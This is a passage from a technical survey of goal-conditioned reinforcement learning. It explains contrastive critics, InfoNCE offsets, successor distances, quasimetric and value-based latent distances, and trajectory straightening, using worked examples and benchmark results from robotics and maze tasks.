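This is the discounted occupancy measure, the share of its future that the agent spends at $g$, with later steps counting for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average delay is 99 steps. The random partner is a future state from some other state and action, so it follows the overall distribution $p(g)$. (With continuous states, these are densities instead of probabilities.)

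Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(f(s,a,g^+))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-)))\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $g^+$ is the true partner and $g^-$ the random one. For one particular choice of $s$, $a$ and $g$, true pairs occur at a rate of $p_\gamma(g|s,a)$ and random pairs at a rate of $p(g)$, so the score contributes

$$p_\gamma(g|s,a)\log\sigma(f) + p(g)\log(1-\sigma(f)).$$

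Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(f) = p_\gamma(g|s,a)/(p_\gamma(g|s,a) + p(g))$, and therefore

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p_\gamma(g \mid s,a) - \log p(g).$$

If an agent received a reward of $1-\gamma$ for every step spent at the goal, its expected return would equal $p_\gamma(g|s,a)$. The critic is therefore the logarithm of an expected return, minus a term that depends only on the goal. The policy learns to pick the action with the highest score. The designer doesn't have to define a distance, but also no longer decides how much a near miss is worth. An outcome short of the goal has value only because the agent may still reach the goal from there.

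### Comparing goals and comparing actions

The term $\log p(g)$ makes scores for different goals hard to compare. Suppose that after a certain action the agent reaches goal 1 with probability 0.2 and goal 2 with probability 0.05.

| | Probability after this action | Overall probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ |
| Goal 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | $\log 5 = 1.61$ |

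Goal 2 scores higher, although the agent is only a quarter as likely to reach it as goal 1, because the action makes goal 2 five times as likely as it is on average and goal 1 half as likely. If the designer added recordings that raised goal 2's overall probability to 0.1, its score would fall to −0.69, even if the agent's chance of reaching it stayed the same.

This problem doesn't affect the ranking of actions for one fixed goal, because their scores all subtract the same $\log p(g)$. If another action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.3, it scores $\log 0.75 = -0.29$ and beats the first action's −0.69. An agent that has to match one photograph can therefore use the critic as it is, but an agent that can choose between two acceptable photographs would tend to pick the one that is rarer in the data. Adding $\log p(g)$ back would correct the comparison, but it would have to be estimated,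 which is difficult for images. Eysenbach and colleagues consider avoiding that estimate much of the appeal of contrastive learning.

### The offset in InfoNCE

Many contrastive methods replace the yes-or-no classifier with InfoNCE, the softmax loss described earlier, which here trains the model to identify which of several candidate goals is paired with a given state and action. Adding any number $b(s,a)$ to all the candidates' scores multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. The optimum is therefore $f^*(s,a,g) + b(s,a)$ for an arbitrary function $b$.

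This offset can change which action the agent picks. Suppose action 1 reaches a goal with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and the goal's overall probability is 0.4. The correct scores are −0.69 and −1.39. With $b = 0$ for action 1 and $b = 1$ for action 2, the scores become −0.69 and −0.39, so the policy picks action 2, the worse action, even though the loss is the same.

Eysenbach and colleagues discourage such offsets with a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax's denominator, weighted by 0.01. This penalty pushes $b$ toward the same value for every state and action. Another remedy is to measure the offset, which *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) does by averaging $\exp f$ over random goals. The average would be 1 without an offset, so with one it equals $e^{b(s,a)}$.

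One can also train in the reverse direction, to identify which of several state-action pairs led to a given goal. This backward InfoNCE leaves an offset that depends only on the goal, so it can't affect the choice of action. Using both directions leaves only a constant offset.

| Loss | Free offset | Ranking of actions for one goal | Ranking of goals for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | none | fixed | fixed |
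| InfoNCE, choosing among goals | any function of state and action | open | fixed |
| Backward InfoNCE | any function of the goal | fixed | open |
| Both directions | one constant | fixed | fixed |

Where the last column reads "fixed", the ranking is still relative to each goal's overall frequency, as in the example of the two goals.

### Fixed inner products, open distances

Even a loss that fixes every inner product does not fully determine the encodings. As in matrix factorisation, replacing $\phi$ by $A\phi$ and $\psi$ by $A^{-\top}\psi$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of its inverse, keeps every inner product but can change distances. In the table below, the second row comes from the first by halving the first coordinate of $\phi$ and doubling its second, while doubling the first coordinate of $\psi$ and halving its second.

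| | $\phi(s,a_1)$ | $\phi(s,a_2)$ | $\psi(g)$ | Inner products with $\psi(g)$ | Distances to $\psi(g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1.41 and 1.00 |
| Rescaled | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0.5) | 2 and 1 | 1.12 and 2.50 |

Action $a_1$ is better by inner product in both rows, but $a_2$ is better by Euclidean distance in the first row and $a_1$ in the second. A designer who trains with inner products and then rewards the agent for reducing a distance is using a quantity that training didn't determine.

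Linear maps are almost the only freedom left, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved for a large family of softmax models that includes InfoNCE with an inner product. Write $x$ for the pair $(s,a)$, and suppose that two models with $M$ latent coordinates assign the same probabilities to all candidates. Dividing the probability of candidate $g_A$ by that of $g_B$ cancels the softmax's denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

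$$(\psi'(g_A) - \psi'(g_B))\cdot\phi'(x) = (\psi(g_A) - \psi(g_B))\cdot\phi(x).$$

Now take $M$ such pairs of candidates and put the difference vectors into the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$. The equations become $L'^\top\phi'(x) = L^\top\phi(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then $\phi'(x) = A\phi(x)$ with $A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$, the same matrix for every $x$. Invertibility is a diversity condition, and it requires at least $M + 1$ different candidates. (The goal encoder has slightly more freedom than $\phi$. Adding one fixed vector to every $\psi(g)$ changes all the scores for a given $x$ equally, and in this family that is how the offset $b$ arises.)

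The theorem excludes nonlinear distortions such as stirring, which an autoencoder's loss allows. Roeder and colleagues also trained two small word-embedding models on the same text and found that a linear map brought the two sets of vectors close together. But the theorem only relates trained encoders to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that it doesn't relate them to the true variables behind the data. Two encoders can agree up to a linear map even if both give the block hardly any weight.

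Training on distances removes most of the remaining freedom. Suppose the critic is minus the squared distance,

$$-\lVert\phi - \psi\rVert^2 = 2\,\phi\cdot\psi - \lVert\phi\rVert^2 - \lVert\psi\rVert^2.$$

A stretch keeps the inner product but changes the lengths, so it changes the scores. With enough vectors in general position, only rotations, reflections and a shift of all encodings together leave every score unchanged, and these all preserve distances. Forcing all vectors to length one has a similar effect, for the reason given earlier for cosine similarity.

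A negative distance can never exceed zero, but the log ratio is positive whenever an action makes a goal more likely than average, so a distance critic needs a free offset to fit the data. Eysenbach and colleagues found that normalising the vectors to unit length hurt performance, whereas Zheng and colleagues normalise theirs. Distance critics have become common. According to *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a systematic comparison in 2025 called JaxGCRL found that they perform strongly with the two-directional loss. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the negative of the plain Euclidean distance with backward InfoNCE.

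### The policy behind the data

The probability $p_\gamma(g|s,a)$ describes what happens if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as it did in the recordings. It does not directly measure what a better agent could do.

Suppose a short corridor leads to a junction beside the goal. An agent that enters it and turns toward the goal at the junction arrives in three steps, but the recorded policy makes that turn only 10% of the time and otherwise never reaches the goal. A long corridor takes 20 steps and always ends at the goal. Once at the goal, the agent stays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the short corridor gives a probability of $0.1 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.10$, and entering the long one gives $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. The critic therefore scores the long corridor higher, even though the short one offers a faster route to the goal.

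The recorded behaviour also determines how much weight the critic gives to the block's position relative to the arm's. If the recorded policy moves the arm freely but seldom touches the block, it might go on to match the goal photograph fully with probability 0.3 when the block is in place and the arm is 5 cm off, but with probability 0.01 when the arm is parked and the block is short of the mark. The first outcome then scores higher by $\log 30 \approx 3.4$. Recordings of a robot that often pushes blocks but rarely parks its arm could reverse the order.

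Collecting new data with the improved policy and training again can correct such errors. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round lowers the policy's return by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, provided that training filters out trajectories whose probabilities under the commanded goal and the goal actually reached differ by more than a fraction $\epsilon$. The return can't exceed 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.005. The filter could also hurt performance, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

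Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the occupancy measure of a new policy from old recordings. With probability $1-\gamma$, the true partner is the next state, which the recording contains. Otherwise, it should be a state that the new policy would reach later, which the recording may not contain. In that case, they draw random states and weight each by the critic's estimate of the ratio, computed from the next state and the action the new policy would take there. In small environments where they could tabulate every state, this method needed up to 1,500 times less data than ordinary InfoNCE.

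### Discount and negatives

The designer's choice of $\gamma$ can change which action is best. Suppose one action reaches the goal for certain in 100 steps, while another reaches it in 10 steps with probability 0.5 and otherwise never does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the occupancies are 0.37 for the certain action and 0.45 for the risky one, so the risky action is better. At $\gamma = 0.999$, they are 0.90 and 0.50, so the certain action is better.

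If the random partners come from a distribution $q(g)$, the optimal score is $\log p_\gamma(g|s,a) - \log q(g)$. As long as $q$ doesn't depend on the action, it doesn't change the ideal ranking of actions, but it does affect what the encoders have to represent. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled floor, the walls never move. If the recordings cover 100 levels equally, recognising the level alone adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the score of every true pair, while ten extra steps of travel change the score by only 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An encoder can therefore greatly lower its loss by representing the walls.

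*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) draws some of the random partners from the same trajectory. The walls are then identical in the true and random pairs, so only features that change over time can separate them, and the encodings drop the constant context. The change took a few lines of code and improved performance. However, sampling this way can also remove a feature the designer cares about from the latent space if that feature stays constant in the recordings.

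### The successor distance

The raw score fails as a distance even for one policy and one data set, because it depends on how long the agent stays at the goal. If the agent arrives after $n$ steps and remains there, $p_\gamma(g|s) = \gamma^n$. If it passes through once, the value is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the logarithms differ by 4.6, the same change that 458 extra steps of travel would produce. The score also doesn't assign zero distance from a state to itself.

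Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct both problems by subtracting the score of a state from the score that the goal gets when the agent is already there. The overall frequency $p(g)$ cancels, leaving the successor distance

$$d_{SD}(s,g) = \min_\pi\Big[\log p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid g) - \log p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid s)\Big],$$

where the minimum is over policies $\pi$. In the example of the two goals, suppose that an agent already at goal 1 has an occupancy of 0.8 there, and an agent at goal 2 has 0.5. For that fixed behaviour the distances are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $\log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30$, so goal 1 is now nearer, the reverse of the raw scores.

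The distance has a simple interpretation in terms of the hitting time $H$, the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. Before that moment it spends no time at the goal. Afterwards its future looks as if it had started there, only $H$ steps later, so

$$p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H}]\;p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid g), \qquad d_{SD}(s,g) = \min_\pi\big(-\log \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H}]\big).$$

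If the best route always takes $n$ steps, the successor distance is $n\log(1/\gamma)$, which is proportional to travel time. The distance can also be finite when the agent might never arrive. An agent that arrives in 10 steps with probability 0.5 and otherwise never arrives has an infinite average travel time, but its successor distance is $\log 2 + 0.10 = 0.79$.

Myers and colleagues prove that this is a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the way there and the way back. Positivity holds because $\gamma^H$ never exceeds 1. For the triangle inequality, consider an agent that follows the best policy for a waypoint $w$ and, on arriving, switches to the best policy for $g$. What happens after $w$ doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the discount for the whole trip is the product of the discounts for the two parts. The best policy for going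 from $s$ to $g$ does at least as well as this detour, so

$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H(s\to g)}] \;\ge\; \max_\pi\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H(s\to w)}]\cdot\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H(w\to g)}].$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum and gives $d_{SD}(s,g) \le d_{SD}(s,w) + d_{SD}(w,g)$. (The switching policy has to remember whether it has visited $w$, but for a single goal some policy without memory is always at least as good.)

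Random transitions can make an intermediate state seem farther away than the state that follows it. Suppose the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and from either one to state 4. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance from 1 to 4 is 0.02, but the distance from 1 to 2 is 0.70 because the agent misses state 2 half the time. If the designer doesn't care about the difference between states 2 and 3, an encoder that merges them would remove the extra distance.

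An ordinary inner-product critic already contains this distance for the recorded behaviour, in the form

$$\big(\phi(g,a) - \phi(s,a)\big)\cdot\psi(g).$$

Replacing $\phi$ by $A\phi$ and $\psi$ by $A^{-\top}\psi$ leaves the inner product $\phi^\top\psi$ unchanged, so it is identifiable, unlike the Euclidean distance between the same vectors. Identifying it requires a loss without an offset that varies with state and action, which is why Myers and colleagues train in both directions.

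In one version of their method, they train such a critic and then fit the differences with a quasimetric network, which satisfies the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. In the other, they train a critic of the form $c(g) - d(s,a,g)$ directly, where $d$ is a quasimetric network and $c$ absorbs the goal's offset, and then discard $c$. The triangle inequality lets the network combine trajectories. If one trajectory goes from $s$ to $w$ and another from $w$ to $g$, the distance from $s$ to $g$ can't exceed the sum of the distances from $s$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $g$, even if no single trajectory covers the whole route.

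They tested this in a two-dimensional navigation task with four types of recorded trajectory, where reaching many of the goals required combining parts of several. An agent using the learned distance reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross mazes from fixed recordings, the direct version succeeded in 68% to 90% of trials across six data sets. Contrastive RL without the quasimetric succeeded in 49% to 80%, and the gap was widest in the largest mazes. These figures come from small networks and from each method's best point during training, so they may overstate the performance of all the methods. The theory assumes discrete states, and the distance is infinite if the goal can't be reached.

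### From recorded behaviour to the best behaviour

The definition of $d_{SD}$ takes the best policy, but contrastive training estimates the distance for the policy in the recordings. The triangle inequality alone doesn't close this gap, because the distances of a single mediocre policy also satisfy it. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, add two constraints, treating a state with a chosen action, $(s,a)$, as a point of its own:

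$$d\big(s,(s,a)\big) = 0, \qquad e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big].$$

The first constraint sets the distance from a state $s$ to each state-action pair $(s,a)$ to zero. By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d((s,a),g)$ for every action, so a state is at least as close to the goal as its closest state-action pair. The second constraint propagates distances back from the next state $s'$, averaging over random transitions but not over the agent's choices. In the two-corridor example, the recorded behaviour gives a distance of 2.33 for the short corridor and 0.20 for the long one. Applying the constraints lets the agent choose the correct turn at the junction, which reduces the short corridor's distance to 0.03.

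Repeatedly applying the constraints provably leads to the best policy's successor distance, provided the recordings cover every state and action. The contrastive loss is backward InfoNCE, with the negative of the quasimetric as its critic. Requiring every state to be at distance zero from itself then fixes the goal's offset.

The table gives success rates on part of OGBench, a set of tasks for learning from fixed recordings. "Stitch" data sets contain only short trajectories, and "teleport" mazes move the agent at random. Quasimetric RL is an earlier method that assumes predictable outcomes.

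| Data set | 2025 method | 2024 method | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23.0% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitch | 37.3% | 29.0% | 10.8% | 18.4% |
| Point, teleport maze, stitch | 29.3% | 15.7% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitch, from images | 26.6% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, full routes, from images | 40.1% | 37.3% | 47.2% | 0.1% |

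The new constraints help most where the agent has to combine short recordings, as the theory predicts. When the recordings contain full routes, plain contrastive RL can still do better. In the point maze with teleports, a method that learns a value function without a quasimetric reached 44.4%, well above all four. The designer also has to set the strength of the constraints, which Myers and colleagues choose based on how much stitching and randomness they expect.

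### Longer actions and sharper critics

In their original experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues compared contrastive RL with methods that learn from a success signal, imitate successful trajectories or model future states. Only contrastive RL made any progress from image input on two tasks in which a robot arm pushes a puck or moves an object between bins, though it succeeded in fewer than half the trials. Adding an autoencoder or image alterations to a standard method helped less than switching to the contrastive critic.

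A larger recent improvement came from conditioning the critic on a sequence of actions instead of a single action. In *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), the critic becomes $\phi(s, a_1,\dots,a_H)\cdot\psi(g)$ and the policy outputs all $H$ actions at once. The sampling of future states stays the same. With $H = 3$, the average success rate rose by 93% in relative terms over 11 tasks where the agent collected its own data, and by 32% over 18 manipulation tasks where it learned from fixed recordings.

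Most of the gain with fixed recordings came from noisy ones. On puzzles where a robot arm presses buttons, success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy recordings but fell slightly, from 29% to 28%, with clean ones. Success also fell on some tasks with noisy recordings, such as moving a single cube, where it dropped from 86% to 74%.

The ratio the critic estimates may explain part of this pattern. When the critic scores a sequence of actions, the recorded policy takes over only after step $H$. In the two-corridor example, a three-action critic could score the correct turn, at 0.97, instead of averaging over a policy that usually turns the wrong way. Korniak and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, that a sequence carries more information about the goal than a single action. They leave open why noise amplifies the benefit.

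One experiment tested this explanation by measuring how often the critic picked the true future state out of a batch, using noisy recordings of a robot arm moving a cube. A critic given only the state achieved most of the accuracy. Adding one action improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 actions improved it by about 9.5. Another experiment transferred what a critic trained on action sequences had learned to a critic that takes single actions. On three data sets, the resulting policy outperformed ordinary contrastive RL by roughly 30% to 100% for most of training, although it chose one action at a time.

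A more accurate critic didn't always produce a better agent. Success peaked at about 72% with five-action sequences and fell almost to zero with 30-action sequences, where the critic was most accurate. When Korniak and colleagues transferred the 30-action critic's estimates to a five-action critic and trained a new policy on it, success recovered to about 50%. The 30-action critic therefore contained useful information about how to reach the goal, but the original policy had failed to find good 30-action sequences.

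## Distances trained to track travel time, value or reward

A contrastive critic estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to lead to a goal. A designer can instead choose what distance should mean before training, such as the number of steps to the goal, and train the latent space or a small network on top of it to match. That choice can then determine how much a misplaced arm counts relative to a misplaced block, which would otherwise be a side effect of training for image prediction or reconstruction.

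### Cosine similarity and travel time

In 2021 Mendonca and colleagues compared two rewards in the same agent. The cosine reward put too much weight on the robot's own position. The other reward was the negative of a travel time predicted by a network. The agent's world model simulated trajectories of the current policy, and the network learned to predict how many steps separated two images from the same trajectory. Pairs from different trajectories got the largest possible label, so the agent preferred images it had seen connected by a trajectory.

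| Goals | Success, cosine | Success, travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Poses of a walker | 73.1% | 36.7% |

A robot arm can cross the scene in a few steps, so travel time depends mostly on where the objects are. In the pose tasks, the robot is alone in the picture, so image similarity is a good guide from the start, while the agent has to learn travel time from scratch.

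Travel time weights errors by how long they take to correct, which need not match how much they matter. Suppose parking the arm takes one more step, but getting the block onto its mark takes 15. Travel time then favours the plan that places the block, as the photographer probably wanted. But flipping a light switch also takes one step, so travel time gives a light left on the same weight as a badly parked arm, even if the photographer cares most about the light being off.

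### Steps counted in recordings

Most systems learn travel time from recordings, and a recording may not show the fastest route. If $D^*(o_i, o_j)$ is the smallest number of steps from observation $o_i$ to a later observation $o_j$, then

$$D^*(o_i, o_j) \le j - i.$$

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, point out this inequality but still use $j - i$ as the training target, as a proxy for progress. They add a small network to LeWorldModel that outputs a distance, which may differ by direction. A Smooth L1 loss (squared for small errors, absolute for large ones) fits this distance to the step counts, and a penalty pushes pairs from different recordings at least a fixed margin apart. The penalty can be wrong because two recordings may pass through the same state.

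Distances learned from recorded travel times can build the demonstrator's pace into the goal. Suppose a route needs 4 steps, but three quarters of the recordings take 20. A squared-error loss would fit a distance of 16, and Smooth L1 would fit 19.7. If the demonstrator were equally slow everywhere, all distances would grow by the same factor and their rankings would not change. But people usually slow down for delicate work. If a demonstrator takes three times as long as necessary when handling the block but moves the arm at full speed, block errors count three times as much relative to arm errors.

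Planning with the learned travel time raised success from LeWorldModel's 97.4% to 100.0% in Two-Room. In Reacher, success rose from 96.0% to 97.0%, which is within the noise. In Push-T, the learned travel time ordered states by time better than Euclidean distance did (rank correlation 0.91 against 0.79) but led to much worse plans with the same trained models. Nearly all its failures came after the pusher had touched the block. Bai and Xiong conclude that the task then depends on fine control of position and angle, and that a ranking by progress is too coarse for this. An error of a few degrees in the block's angle may take only a step or two to correct, so it would add little to travel time even when it determines whether the plan succeeds.

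Temporal training can still improve the encoder. In Cube, the planning score with ordinary Euclidean distance rose from 68.0% to 82.2% when the encoder was also trained on step counts. The designer of such a system chooses the step as the unit and sets the margin for unconnected pairs, while the recordings determine how many steps each error counts as.

Yu and Ye use less of the recording: only the order of its states. From each one they take an anchor state $z_t$, a later state and a still later one, and train their small network with

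$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big), \qquad m = 1.$$

The loss is zero once the later state is farther from the anchor than the earlier one by at least $m$. A uniformly slow demonstrator does no harm, but the loss does not determine a unique distance. In the paper's settings, offsets reach 23 model steps and the two later states are at least two steps apart. Distances of $k$ and of $5\sqrt{k}$ for states $k$ steps apart then both give zero loss. These distances rank a recording's states identically but can lead to different preferences between gambles and between sequences of rewards summed over time. The loss also does not compare states from different recordings. If one recording ends with the arm out of place and another with the block off its mark, the ranking of those two end states depends on how the network generalises.

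Even so, the ranking cost raised average success over four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0% with the encoder and predictor frozen. The gain was largest for a four-legged robot in a maze (18.0% to 58.7%) and smallest in Push-T (40.0% to 51.3%). Success in Cube rose from 32.0% to 63.3%, but Yu and Ye also shortened the planner's initial horizon for that task from four model steps to two, so the new cost may not explain the whole gain.

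### A goal cost learned from successes

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos also train on whether each attempt succeeded, which recordings alone don't show. They freeze the encoder and world model and fit a small adapter that transforms encodings before the planner compares them. The agent starts close to a goal, where the raw distance already works. After filtering loops out of each successful attempt, they train the adapter to place later observations nearer the goal than earlier ones. The agent then starts from farther away, using the improved distance, and the cycle repeats. Failed attempts contribute weaker comparisons, based on how close they came to successful routes.

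On 50 matched problems per task, with goals that the adapter had not trained on, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. On the 23 two-room problems where a wall blocked the straight path, planning solved 4 with the raw cost and 22 with the adapted cost. The adapter also carried over to rooms with the wall and doorway moved, where it ordered 85.8% of pairs of positions correctly by walking distance, compared with 71.9% for the raw cost, although this test didn't include planning.

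The success signal lets the designer specify what matters. If success means that the block is on its mark, successful attempts will end with the arm in many different places, which should lead the adapter to give the arm's position less weight. But the designer then needs a test for success, which the goal photograph was supposed to replace, and a way to start the agent at chosen distances. Training the two-room adapter took 6,121 attempts, even though only two numbers vary in that world.

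### Value functions and the discount

A value function can recover short routes from slow recordings by combining their best parts. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, charge the agent 1 for every step away from the goal and train the encoder $E$ so that

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g)\rVert_2$$

approximates the best achievable return. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, with $s$ not yet at the goal, the error is

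$$x = -1 + \gamma V(s',g) - V(s,g),$$

and the loss is $|\tau - \mathbf{1}_{x<0}|\,x^2$, with $\tau$ close to 1. Moves that turn out better than the current estimate therefore count more than moves that turn out worse. Suppose the recordings leave a state equally often by a move that implies 4 steps to the goal and by one that implies 20. An ordinary squared loss ($\tau = 0.5$) fits a distance of 12, and $\tau = 0.9$ fits 5.6. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the distance approaches 4.

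The same calculation is wrong when chance, not the agent, determines whether the outcome is the 4 or the 20. The agent can't choose the lucky outcome, but minimizing the loss still gives 5.6. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge this bias in random environments.

With this reward, a state $n$ steps from the goal should have a latent distance of $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from 10 to 20 steps away adds 8.6 to the distance, but moving from 200 to 210 adds only 1.3. Small training errors can hide a difference that small, and Destrade and colleagues give this as one reason the learned values are unreliable far from the goal. The discount the designer chooses therefore determines how far from the goal the distance remains useful.

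The table gives success rates for planning in a room with a wall, using recordings with small or large steps, and in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data.

| Encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss with a variance term | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value loss, Euclidean | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value loss, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value and prediction losses together, quasimetric | 61% | 85% | 43% |

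The Euclidean version did worse than plain prediction in the mazes, and adding the prediction loss lowered success everywhere. An encoding that is easy to predict may not have distances that equal values.

Euclidean space also can't represent every set of travel times. For example, if three corridors, each one step long, meet at a junction, their far ends are one step from the junction and two steps from one another. In Euclidean space, two ends can be that far apart only if they are on opposite sides of the junction, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. Spacing the ends evenly around the junction puts them 1.73 apart. On larger maps, the network has to distort some distances, and which ones it distorts depends on how often each pair is sampled in training.

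### One-way doors

Suppose a door opens only from room A into room B, and the way back takes 50 steps through a corridor. The goal is in room A, beside the door. One plan leaves the agent just past the door, 50 steps from the goal, and another leaves it in room A, 10 steps from the goal. A symmetric distance must be the same in both directions through the door. If the recordings contain only trips from A to B, it will be about 1, and the planner will send the agent through the door.

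Yu and Ye's distance is symmetric, and their training makes this problem worse. The loss ranks later states by their distance from an earlier anchor, while the planner ranks earlier states by their distance to a later goal. Treating these rankings as equivalent assumes that the agent could follow its recorded trajectories in reverse.

Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces*, make this assumption explicit by requiring that the agent can undo every action. Their loss sets the latent distance between consecutive states to 1 and pushes random pairs apart. They prove that the distances needn't equal travel times for an agent to take a shortest route by always moving to the available state nearest the goal. It is enough that outcomes are predictable and the distances put states in the right order for every goal.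 The three-corridor layout meets the ordering condition, since 1 is still less than 1.73.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, drop the symmetry. They prove that the optimal costs of reaching goals always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs in some environment. They train a quasimetric network by solving

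$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}[d(s,g)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le c(s,s') \text{ for every recorded move},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the move. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $s$ to $g$ can't exceed the total cost of any recorded path between them. Maximising the average distance stretches each one until it equals the cost of the cheapest path, much as pulling two objects apart tightens the shortest chain between them. With full coverage, predictable outcomes and a flexible enough network, the result is exactly the optimal cost.

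This handles the one-way door, because a recorded trip from A to B puts no limit on the distance from B to A. It also handles a demonstrator who pauses or takes detours, since a longer path doesn't loosen the limit set by a shorter one. Half-sized steps are harder to correct for, because if no recording contains a full-sized step, even the shortest recorded path is too long. Luck can make the distance too short, because one lucky transition can count as a move the agent could choose.

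Wang, Torralba and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. It scored 85.6 over nine goals, where perfect planning would score 100, compared with 73.3 for the same loss with a symmetric distance. For the hilltop alone, the scores were 95.9 and 96.1, so the symmetric distance did no harm. Some of the advantage of quasimetrics elsewhere may come from their flexibility, since Destrade and colleagues found an improvement even where the true travel times are symmetric.

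The designer could set the cost $c$ to 1 for an ordinary move and 100 for one that knocks over a vase. The learned distance would then reflect that penalty as well as the number of steps. The latent vectors themselves remain arbitrary, because the network that computes the distance can undo any reparametrization. Wang, Torralba and colleagues therefore train their predictor of the next latent vector by measuring its errors with the learned quasimetric instead of squared differences, whose scale they call meaningless.

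### Straightened trajectories

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, keep the Euclidean distance and change the shape of the paths. Let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ be the latent step from one frame to the next. They add to the JEPA prediction loss the term

$$1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert},$$

which is zero when two consecutive steps point the same way. On a straight path with equal steps, Euclidean distance is proportional to elapsed time.

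However, the term controls only the angle. Latent positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 10, 11 along a line are equally straight. Every invertible linear map sends straight lines to straight lines, so if all paths are straight, stretching the block's direction a hundredfold leaves the term at zero. Straightening can make distance grow steadily along a path, but it doesn't determine how much the block's movement counts relative to the arm's.

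The experiments used gradient descent as the planner, with goals at most 25 steps away. With a small trainable network on top of frozen DINOv2 features, and replanning after every step, straightening raised success from 81% to 100% in a U-shaped maze and from 79% to 85% in Push-T. Without replanning, maze success rose from 44% to 94%. The maze recordings were far from expert, yet the latent distances closely followed the shortest routes. When Push-T goals were 50 steps away instead, the same encoder did no better with straightening (24%) than without it (27%). Wang, Bounou and colleagues say that irreversible environments may need a directional cost.

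A latent path should sometimes bend, for example when the agent turns. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) therefore matches the angles between latent steps to the angles between the actions that caused them. Under linear dynamics, its loss reaches zero only if the state doesn't drift by itself and actions of equal size cause latent steps of equal size in every direction. This fixes the relative scale of latent directions in units of action, so that scale depends on how the designer scales the controls. With 128 candidate plans per round, the method beat LeWorldModel by up to 20 percentage points and a straightened LeWorldModel by up to 12.6.

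### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation metrics define closeness by consequences instead of travel. *MICo* (2021) credits the idea to Ferns and colleagues (2004): two states are close if they yield similar immediate rewards and lead to next states that are also close. For a fixed policy $\pi$,

$$d_\pi(s,s') = |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(s')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot|s),\, P_\pi(\cdot|s')\big),$$

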